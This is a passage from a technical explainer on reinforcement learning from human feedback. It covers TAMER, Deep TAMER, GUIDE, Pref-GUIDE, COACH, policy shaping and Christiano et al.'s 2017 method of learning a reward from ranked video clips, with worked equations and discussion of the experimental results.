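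$$c = \int_a^b f_{\text{delay}}(x)\, dx.$$

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely and that no others occur. The density is then 2.5 per second inside this window and zero outside it. If the key press comes just as a step ends, the four latest steps have these credits:

| Step | Time before the key press | Overlap with the window | Credit |
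|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | None | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The program combines the features of these steps, weighted by credit, and treats the result as a single example. Suppose the model predicts 0.2, 0.4 and 0 for the three steps that have credit, most recent first. The combined prediction is $0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.375 \times 0.4 + 0.375 \times 0 = 0.2$. If the trainer sends $h = 1$, the error is 0.8, and the update raises the predictions for all three steps. Some of the praise goes to actions the trainer didn't mean to praise. Those errors should shrink over many key presses, because the action the trainer likes is present every time while the actions around it vary.

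TAMER does not account for feedback about what the agent is going to do. People do give such feedback, as when someone shouts "No!" at a dog that is staring at a cupcake. Knox, Fasel and Stone cite an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which trainers could reward an agent in a virtual kitchen for particular objects. When the agent faced an empty bowl or tray, 15 of 18 people gave a reward for that object before the agent had touched it. TAMER would assign such a reward to whatever the agent had just been doing.

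### Results in Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, pressing "p" for positive and "n" for negative. They could press a key several times for emphasis. Each practised for two runs, and the third run counted. The researchers expected it to take about 15 minutes, and promised the best trainer a bottle of Russian vodka or a dinner. By the third game, the agents were clearing an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned from the game's own reward, the number of lines cleared:

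| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Genetic algorithm | About 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | About 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method are both forms of *policy search*, which tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that score well. They learned nothing for hundreds of games but eventually cleared thousands of times as many lines as TAMER.

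Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they didn't think they could make the agent any better. Knox and Stone's *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping* demonstrated a version in 2010 that was "anecdotally five to ten times" better. That would be several hundred lines a game, still far fewer than with policy search.

Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car, where the agent loses one point at every time step. Each person did three runs of 20 episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone tuned one Sarsa agent to collect the most reward over 3 episodes and another to do so over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the Sarsa agent tuned for 3 episodes throughout the run. They beat the one tuned for 20 for the first five episodes, after which the two were about level. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents collected more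 reward than either Sarsa agent.

Results varied considerably between trainers. Agents taught by the best five trainers beat both Sarsa agents throughout, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-episode Sarsa agent. Sorting trainers by their results exaggerates this gap, since luck affects the order. Technical knowledge made little difference, as the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen. The comparison leaves out both the trainers' practice and the fifty or more rounds of tuning for Sarsa.

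In both tasks, the trainers knew the measure of performance and were told to maximise it. Those with a background in AI first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the goal, and were told that merely reaching it was not good enough. A written reward already defined success, and the trainers mostly supplied knowledge of how to achieve it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that approval can speed up learning, but they don't test whether it can define a goal that nobody has managed to write down.

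### Combining approval with the game's reward

TAMER agents learned quickly but levelled off early, so Knox and Stone looked for a way to combine the trainer's feedback with the environment's reward. Their 2010 paper, *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, describes human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the reward as poor in information but flawless. The reward is flawless by definition, because it determines which behaviour counts as best.

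They took two models $\hat{H}$ from the Mountain Car study, one from a typical trainer and one from the best of the nineteen. They then trained Sarsa agents for 500 episodes with eight ways of using the predicted approval. The results below are for total reward over the run, compared with Sarsa alone:

| Use of the predicted approval | Result |
|---|---|
| Add it to the reward, with a weight that shrinks over time | Better |
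| Add it to the features from which Sarsa estimates returns | Worse |
| Use it as the initial Q-values | No consistent gain |
| Add it permanently to the Q-values | Better |
| Offer TAMER's choice as an extra action | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
| Add it to the Q-values only when choosing an action (*action biasing*) | Best |
| Let TAMER choose some of the actions, less and less often (*control sharing*) | Second best |
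| Turn it into a potential for reward shaping | Little effect |

Several combined agents ended up performing better than Sarsa alone, even when Sarsa had twice as many episodes. Potential-based shaping may have helped little because a potential assigns values to states, whereas the trainers' signals seem to indicate mainly which action is better in a given state.

Each method in this comparison used the best of four to six settings for the strength of the trainer's influence. In 2012, Knox and Stone tested the four successful methods over a range of settings and on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing did best again, while adding approval to the reward made no significant difference on the new task. They concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of actions, and worse the more it interferes with what the agent learns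 from the reward. In action biasing, the reward alone defines the goal, and the trainer only influences which actions the agent tries.

Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, found a more dramatic failure. They trained agents for ten episodes at a time while the agents also learned from the game's reward. At first, both action biasing and adding approval to the reward improved performance. But within 50 episodes of the end of training, the performance of the agents with approval added to their reward collapsed, and it took about 100 episodes to recover.

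The two methods differ only in how they discount approval. If the agent's reward is $R + \hat{H}$, the return it expects from an action splits into two parts:

$$Q(s_0, a_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat{H}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

In Mountain Car, $\gamma$ is 1, so the second part adds up predicted approval over the whole future. If approval has a discount factor of 0, only its first term remains, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum of expected reward and $\hat{H}(s_0, a_0)$, which is action biasing. The collapse came only after the agents had time to learn the long sums, and Knox, Setapen and Stone took this as support for TAMER's choice of $\gamma = 0$. They left open whether a small discount factor above zero might help.

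An agent that followed some of the trained models alone did well from most starting points but drove back and forth forever from others. Sarsa agents that used these flawed models for action biasing did about as well as those with sound models, because the game's reward corrected the error. These results come from two trainers, both of whom co-wrote the paper.

### Deep TAMER

The linear model in the 2009 experiments needed a short list of useful features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced that model with a neural network that takes a video game's pixels as input. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can spin it once on its way to the pins. Reinforcement learning systems of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270 after days of training, probably because the reward is sparse.

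A person can't supply enough feedback in a few minutes to train a large network from scratch, so Warnell and colleagues first trained part of the network to compress game screens, using images from random play. This part reduced the two latest screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. The trainer's feedback then had to train only the small network that takes those 100 numbers as input. The program also stored every signal and reused it many times. Trainers gave about one signal every 25 time steps, while the program updated the network from stored signals every 10 steps.

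Deep TAMER treats delay more loosely than the original. It assumes a reaction time between 0.2 and 4 seconds, and compares the signal $h$ with the prediction for each step in that window separately:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t c_t \,\big(\hat{H}(s_t, a_t) - h\big)^2$$

At about 20 steps a second, the window covers 76 steps, each of which gets about 1.3% of the credit. One key press therefore labels dozens of actions that the trainer probably wasn't thinking about. This matters less in Bowling than it would in most games, since only a few decisions affect each throw.

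Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a fresh agent for 15. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end of the session. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two leading reinforcement learning methods and the original TAMER, which five people trained on the same screens, learned nothing useful in the same 15 minutes.

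The agents could outplay their trainers because judging a throw is easier than making one. Agents trained with Deep TAMER also learned clearly faster, and reached clearly higher final scores, than agents trained on the game's own reward. But this result comes from one game, chosen because reinforcement learning did badly at it.

### Live feedback since Deep TAMER

TAMER and Deep TAMER are now mainly of historical interest. Lambert counts TAMER among the first methods to resemble how developers now train language models on human feedback, but that training grew out of comparisons between pieces of behaviour rather than approval of single actions. Research on live feedback has continued on a smaller scale, with different answers to the questions Knox and Stone raised.

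Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, object that most earlier studies had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers, and tested simple tasks. They recruited 50 people with no knowledge of the algorithm. Instead of pressing keys, the trainers moved a mouse up and down a scale to give the agent a continuous score at every step. The program added this score to the game's sparse reward and also trained a second network to imitate the trainer's scoring. After 10 minutes, this network replaced the trainer. The method raised success rates by up to 30% over reinforcement learning without a trainer.

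GUIDE adds approval to the reward, the same approach that failed in Mountain Car. It may work here because episodes in two of its three tasks, finding a treasure in a maze and catching an opponent, last at most 15 seconds, so an agent can't collect much approval by putting off the goal. GUIDE's success also shows that the case for $\gamma = 0$, which rests on a few small tasks, doesn't hold in every setting.

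The same recordings are also relevant to Knox and Stone's guess that trainers change their standards. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) compared moments at least 100 steps apart in which the agent did nearly the same thing, and found that the trainer had often scored them very differently. They attribute this to rising expectations, although lapses of attention would produce the same pattern.

The remedy is to compare scores with each other instead of treating them as absolute. The program takes ten consecutive scores, covering about 5 seconds, and turns them into 45 comparisons, assuming that a trainer's standard hardly changes in so short a time. Two scores that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. The program fits a reward model to each trainer's comparisons, then takes a vote across all 50 trainers' models to decide which pieces of behaviour are better.

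A reward model trained on a single person's comparisons worked better than GUIDE's imitation of the raw scores with the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, but it did slightly worse on the treasure hunt with all 50 trainers. The voting version beat GUIDE in all three tasks. It also beat agents trained on a dense reward written by experts in both tasks that had one.

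## COACH (2017): reading the same approval as advice about the current policy

TAMER treats a trainer's score as a stable property of the action, while Pref-GUIDE keeps only the order of scores given a few seconds apart. Both designs rest on a guess about what the trainer meant by a +1. Researchers have worked with four main interpretations:

| What +1 means | What the agent does with the signal $f$ | Method |
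|---|---|---|
| A reward to collect | Seeks the highest total $f_1 + \gamma f_2 + \gamma^2 f_3 + \dots$ | Standard reinforcement learning |
| A stable score for the action | Picks the action with the highest predicted score, $\hat{H}(s,a)$ | TAMER |
| A label marking the action as right | Estimates the chance that the action is right, $\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$ | Policy shaping |
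| An estimate of the action's advantage, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ | Changes the policy's parameters by $\alpha f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$ | COACH |

Here $\Delta$ is the number of approvals of an action minus the number of disapprovals, $C$ is the probability that a signal is correct, and $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the policy. $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ are the expected returns from an action and from a state under the current policy $\pi$. The interpretation of feedback hardly matters if the agent has only one decision to make, such as which lever to press, but in a task with many steps, different interpretations of the same feedback can lead to opposite behaviour.

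### Adding up approvals

Suppose that a trainer in the grid world gives +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for other moves, and that the agent has no other reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the shortest route earns

$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^5 \approx 4.69.$$

An agent that takes five of these steps and then moves back and forth beside the goal forever earns 6.89. Each signal was a sensible judgment of a single move, but reaching the goal ends the approvals, so the agent earns more by never reaching it.

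In this example, disapproval removes the loop only if the trainer gives −0.71 or lower for each backward step. A lower discount factor also helps, and if $\gamma$ is below about 0.62, the agent prefers the goal even without any disapproval.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used such loops to find out what people intend by their feedback. A trainer who thinks of approvals as incentives should avoid creating a loop, or remove it when the learner starts to exploit it. A trainer who uses approvals to point out correct actions has no reason to worry about loops, because the intended learner works out which policy $\pi^*$ the trainer has in mind:

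$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

In the first set of experiments, people gave feedback on single moves by virtual dogs. In the second, they trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve over time. In the third, they taught real learning algorithms, some of which added up the feedback while others inferred the target policy. Across all three, Ho and colleagues found that people had a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. This is evidence against adding up approvals, but it doesn't show which of the other three interpretations is right.

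In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone had already found the same loops, which they called "positive circuits" and traced to people's tendency to give more positive than negative feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, followed up with four new user studies and two experiments on earlier data. Their agents fitted a model of the trainer's feedback, as TAMER does, and then maximised the discounted sum of the predicted feedback. This let the researchers vary the discount factor $\gamma$ and see which setting produced the behaviour the trainer wanted.

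The results favoured heavy discounting in tasks that end at a goal. Earlier researchers had chosen low discount factors for human feedback, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, but no one had remarked on the pattern. Values below 0.9 are rare with hand-specified rewards. One human-feedback project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so approval one second in the future counted for only about 13% of its full value.

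Another remedy is to stop the task from ending. If reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start cell and the return keeps accumulating, an agent that repeats the shortest route earns +1 on every step, for a return of 10, compared with 6.89 for pacing beside the goal. Knox and Stone found that this change reduced the problem in simple tasks and sometimes removed it. They describe the result as the first success at learning from human reward with a high discount factor. They also found that such agents gained a higher-level understanding of the task, whereas a TAMER agent learns only which action the trainer likes in each state.

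These agents planned by going through every state in turn, which is impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone focused planning on states near the agent's current position, people's positive bias caused problems even in tasks that never ended.

Adding up approvals can work when trainers are careful. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which a trainer gave rewards of +0.5 or −0.5. The agent learned useful policies from consistent feedback but performed worse when the feedback became inconsistent.

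### Treating approval as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, avoid the loop by not treating feedback as a quantity at all. They take each signal as a statement that an action is right or wrong, which may be mistaken. (Policy shaping is different from reward shaping.) If a trainer is correct 80% of the time and has approved of an action three times and disapproved once, then $\Delta = 2$, and the probability that the action is right is

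$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94.$$

If the trainer is correct only 55% of the time, the same record gives 0.60. At 50%, the result would always be 0.5, because the signals would carry no information.

The agent also learns from the environment's reward, which gives it a second estimate of how likely each action is to be best. The program multiplies the two estimates and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The trainer's influence therefore grows as signals accumulate, and the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward an approval is worth.

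Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of the learning algorithm without a teacher and 1 is the highest possible. With a perfect teacher that commented on every move in Pac-Man, policy shaping scored 0.77. Action biasing, one of the two most successful methods in Knox and Stone's comparison, scored 0.58, and adding approval to the reward scored 0.54. When the teacher was correct only 55% of the time, policy shaping fell to −0.01, while the other two fell to −0.33 and −0.47.

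The test with the unreliable teacher favours policy shaping, because the simulated teacher made mistakes in exactly the way the formula assumes, the researchers supplied the true value of $C$, and they had tuned the other methods for a perfect teacher. In an intermediate case, where the teacher commented on half the moves and was correct 80% of the time, action biasing did better in Pac-Man and policy shaping in Frogger.

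Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers. Each volunteer judged moves in recorded games, and the program assumed that they were correct 70% of the time. The researchers then measured the average score over 1,000 games of learning, on two boards:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
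| Simulated expert | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated expert, which judged moves against one winning strategy and marked any departure as wrong, even when the other move would also have won. The human teachers accepted several good strategies. They gave no feedback about 30% of the time, so how the agent interprets silence matters in practice. Their feedback was least useful when the researchers told them that the agent would take silence as approval.

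### The same step after different behaviour

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a trainer's opinion of an action in a given state doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption online in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without walking through green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishments such as a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

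The researchers had programmed every step in advance. On its first two attempts, the dog behaved in one of three ways. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green cells, an "alright" dog avoided them by a detour, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. On the third attempt, every dog took the detour. Participants therefore judged the same first step from the same cell, but after seeing different behaviour:

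| Behaviour on the first two attempts | Mean score for the step | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed from each of the other two by a statistically significant margin. A model such as TAMER's, which gives each action one stable score, can't represent this pattern.

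The data only partly support MacGlashan and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. A dog that took the detour on all three attempts had not changed its policy, so the step had an advantage of about zero. The dog that got worse should therefore have had the lowest average score of the three, but the unchanged dog did, although the difference between these two groups was not significant. Participants seem to have compared the dog with the behaviour they wanted as well as with its past. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, similarly describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour relative to the trainer's desired policy.

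### How COACH changes the policy

The advantage changes as the agent improves. Suppose three actions in some state lead to expected returns of 2, 5 and 8. If the agent nearly always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage of about +3 and deserves approval. Once the agent nearly always picks the best, the middle action's advantage is about −3. The best action's advantage shrinks from about 6 to about 0. A trainer who gives feedback this way rewards improvements, responds more strongly to larger ones, and stops once the agent has learned the task.

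COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an *actor-critic* algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second part of the program that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH replaces the critic with a person. After each signal $f$, it changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}.$$

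Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)$ makes the action more likely. Approval moves them in that direction, and disapproval moves them in the opposite direction. If the agent chooses between two actions and picks "up" with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the fraction $\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)/\pi(s,a)$ for "up" equals one minus that probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a +1 for "up" raises $\theta$ by 0.05 when the agent picks it half the time, but by only 0.01 when it already picks it 90% of the time.

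This rule improves the policy because of a standard result, the policy gradient theorem. If $\rho$ is the policy's expected return, then

$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_s d^\pi(s)\, g(s), \qquad g(s) = \sum_a Q^\pi(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a).$$

The weight $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The sum $g(s)$ covers every action, but the agent takes only one at a time. It takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(s,a)$, so dividing that action's term by this probability makes the average update in that state follow $g(s)$.

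The theorem uses $Q^\pi$, whereas COACH's trainer is supposed to supply the advantage. The difference between them is $V^\pi(s)$, which is the same for every action in a state and drops out of the average:

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\, V^\pi(s) = V^\pi(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

With advantage feedback, the policy's expected return therefore rises until the policy reaches a local optimum, where no small change can improve it.

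The result assumes a lot about the trainer. On average, the signals must equal the advantage of each action under some reward the trainer has in mind, give or take an amount that doesn't depend on the action, so getting the sign right isn't enough. The trainer must also keep track of the agent's current policy, which MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge people can only estimate from what they see the agent do. The online experiment supports a much weaker claim, that feedback depends on past behaviour.

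Shah, Halpern and colleagues examined what happens if trainers give other kinds of feedback in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). They found that COACH's updates lack a factor of $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts the steps since the start of the episode, so it behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1. In their example, the agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10, or right for an immediate 10. Going right is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.6, but COACH would still learn to go left.

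Shah and colleagues' corrected version, E-COACH, includes the missing factor. They prove that it converges when the feedback is the advantage, a one-step reward, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. The last proof assumes that perfect behaviour earns approval forever, giving it a value of $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. It therefore doesn't apply to the grid world, where reaching the goal stops the approvals and the same kind of feedback makes pacing the best policy.

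### COACH and TAMER on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose a movement every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a game controller that could send +1, +4 or −1. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each signal to the decision the robot had made six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier.

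It also passed credit back to older decisions through an *eligibility trace*, a running total of past gradients in which older ones fade. For a +1 or −1, a decision's credit halved with every 0.45 seconds of age. For the +4 button, halving took nearly four minutes, so pressing it rewarded almost everything the robot had done since training began.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. Three were simple: following a ball, hiding from it, and keeping a certain distance from it. The trainer built up the other two in stages. With TAMER, the robot learned only the three simple behaviours.

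In one of the two tasks, the robot had to travel back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. The trainer taught it about each object separately, and TAMER lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. In the other task, the robot had to drive to the cylinder. The trainer taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and then pressed +4. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

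A further test shows how TAMER can forget. The trainer used many rapid approvals to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave a single +1 for staying, and the robot drove forward. TAMER treats each signal as the correct score for the action. If several quick presses had raised the prediction for staying to 4, a single +1 would pull it down towards 1, possibly below the prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any approval makes the action more likely.

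The trials show that the difference between a score and an advantage can matter in practice, but they don't measure how often it does. The only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who used the training strategies that COACH was built to support. A simpler explanation for TAMER's failure with the lure is that it spread each signal over decisions made 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it had no equivalent of the +4 button's long trace.

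### Positive bias

People approve more often than they disapprove, and the effect of this bias depends on how the agent interprets approval. Suppose a trainer adds the same amount to every signal. An agent that adds up approvals then gains by prolonging the episode. A TAMER agent's predictions all rise together, so their order doesn't change, but the agent may never try a better action because it switches actions only when the trainer disapproves. If the agent treats approval as a label, the bias turns some "wrong" labels into "right" ones and makes the trainer less reliable. With COACH, the extra amount cancels out on average, as $V^\pi(s)$ does, but in a short session the agent may reinforce a poor action just because it tried it.

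In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) looked at whether a robot's appearance affects this bias. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed "p" or "n" to approve or disapprove. Each person judged four recordings of a robot with a cute face and four of one with a plainer face. In each set, two attempts succeeded and two clearly failed.

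The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the plain one. The difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.061$, on a one-sided test), so the study is only weak evidence that cuteness matters. But people gave more approval than disapproval even to the plain robot, although half its attempts had failed. (A failed attempt can include good moves, so a ratio of 1 would not necessarily be correct.)

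Eggers and colleagues also tried a version of TAMER that randomly turns some approvals into disapprovals if a trainer often approves of bad actions. It did better than ordinary TAMER in a few short tests with biased feedback. However, it uses the environment's reward to identify bad actions, so it can't help in tasks where nobody has written a reward function.

### Continuous scores and short-term comparisons

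GUIDE returns to adding up the trainer's scores, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the treasure hunt and the chase, the game's own scoring prevents the loop. The game deducts 1 point per step and gives 10 for success. Ji and Chen describe the trainer's scores as lying between −1 and 1, so even constant approval can at most cancel the penalty for delay, and the agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth.

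Zhang and colleagues compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER they adapted to continuous movements. Across all 50 trainers, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher in these two tasks, while the methods performed about equally in bowling. Unlike Deep TAMER, GUIDE also learned from the game's own reward, so the result doesn't show that approval is better understood as a reward than as a stable score.

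GUIDE also handles delay more simply. It assumes that the trainer's scores lag by a constant 2 seconds in bowling and 1 second in the other tasks, values the researchers chose by testing the system on themselves. Because every step has a score, the program doesn't have to infer which action an isolated key press referred to.

Pref-GUIDE needs a weaker assumption about what the scores mean. Suppose that a trainer's score is the quality of the behaviour minus a standard $b$ that rises as the agent improves. For two moments close together, $b$ is nearly the same, so it cancels:

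$$(q_1 - b) - (q_2 - b) = q_1 - q_2$$

The order of two scores from the same 5-second window can therefore be reliable even if the scores drift over a 10-minute session. Comparing scores within a window would also remove a constant positive bias. The comparison works less well if the trainer's standard depends on the situation, as $V^\pi(s)$ does, and the situation changes within the window.

Ji and Chen tested whether the short window matters by comparing scores from any two points in the session instead. The resulting agents performed worse. Performance also dropped when they treated near-equal scores as preferences rather than ties.

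A simpler option than the vote across trainers is to train one reward model on everybody's comparisons. The single model did better than the vote in bowling but worse in the other two tasks, where trainers often disagreed about similar behaviour. Counting how many trainers' models favoured each piece of behaviour worked better than recording only which side had the majority.

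## Learning a reward from ranked video clips (Christiano et al., 2017)

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people for comparisons directly, whereas Pref-GUIDE derives them from a trainer's scores. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and said which was better. A neural network learned from the answers to predict a reward, and the agent trained on the predictions.

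The main reason for this design was to save human time. The Atari agents in the study trained for 50 million time steps, or about 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. A trainer who watched all of it, as TAMER and COACH require, would need 23 working weeks of 40 hours. With the new method, people made 5,500 comparisons for each game. Each comparison showed two clips of 25 steps, so they judged at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.5% of the agent's experience. The reward model supplied a reward for the rest.

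Christiano and colleagues credit Akrour and colleagues (2012 and 2014) with the same basic approach. In that earlier work, people compared whole runs, and the reward was a weighted sum of features the designers chose by hand. Wilson and colleagues (2012) used short clips, but tested their method only on simulated answers and assumed that the program could put the agent into any state. The 2017 study replaced the hand-picked features with neural networks and applied the approach to much harder tasks. It needed about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's experiments, but less than ten times as much human time, because short clips are much quicker to judge than whole runs.

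### Acting, comparing and fitting

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximise the predicted reward $\hat{r}(o, a)$. The $o$ stands for an observation, which in Atari is the last four frames on the screen.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments out of the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
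3. Supervised learning adjusts $\hat{r}$ to fit the answers collected so far.

The agent's new behaviour supplies new clips, people's comparisons of those clips change the reward model, and the new reward model changes the agent's behaviour. Because the reward keeps changing during training, Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient algorithms, which handle such changes better than methods that reuse old experience.

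The program collects comparisons most often at the start and less often as training goes on. In Atari, it first collects 500 comparisons from an agent that moves at random, and trains the reward model on them before the agent starts learning. Otherwise the agent might settle into a bad policy by following an untrained reward model.

Most of the people comparing clips were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short description of each task, so the goal was still put into words, though not into a formula. They were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen", judging only by what they saw in it. For the one-legged Hopper robot, the instructions were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes.

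### From choices to rewards

A person's answer is a choice between two clips, while the agent needs a number for every step. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the chance of preferring a clip depends on the sum of the rewards in it:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

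Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. (Whether people really judge clips by summed reward is a separate question, which Knox and colleagues took up in 2022.)

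Suppose that the predicted rewards add up to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1} \approx 0.73.$$

Training compares these probabilities with the person's answers and minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \big( \mu_1 \log p_1 + \mu_2 \log p_2 \big)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the model's probabilities that the person chooses the first clip and the second clip. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose the first clip and (0, 1) if they chose the second. In the example, choosing the first clip gives a loss of $-\log 0.73$, about 0.31. Choosing the second gives a higher loss, about 1.31, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.27.

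Each update raises the predicted rewards in the preferred clip and lowers them in the other. The size of the push is one minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice, so it is 0.27 after the expected answer and 0.73 after the surprising one. Every step in a clip gets the same push, because the answer doesn't show which moment decided it. The reward model has to solve this credit assignment problem by finding what the preferred clips have in common across hundreds of comparisons. Developers later used the same loss to learn from people's rankings of language-model answers.

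A tie has the label (0.5, 0.5). For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two clips' total predicted rewards are equal, so training moves the totals closer together. The program discards pairs that the person can't compare.

People also press the wrong key now and then, however obvious the answer. Under the formula as it stands, such a slip can do a lot of damage. If the sums differ by 10, the model gives the worse clip a probability of about 0.00005, and one mistaken answer adds 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The probability in the first example becomes

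$$0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.71,$$

which is hardly a change. But no answer can now have a probability below 0.05, so a single mistake can't add more than 3 to the loss.

The formula uses only the difference between the sums. Adding 1 to the reward of every step would raise both sums in an Atari comparison by 25 and leave every probability the same, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point of the reward. They also determine its scale poorly, because an observer who always prefers the clip with more reward would give the same answers if all the rewards were ten times larger. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats a reward learned this way as one member of a class of reward functions that no comparison could tell apart.

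However, the algorithms that train the agent are sensitive to the scale of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Adding a constant to every reward would also matter if the agent could end an episode early. A positive constant would encourage the agent to prolong the episode, as a trainer's positive bias does, and a negative one would encourage it to finish quickly, even by crashing.

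### Three reward models and the choice of questions

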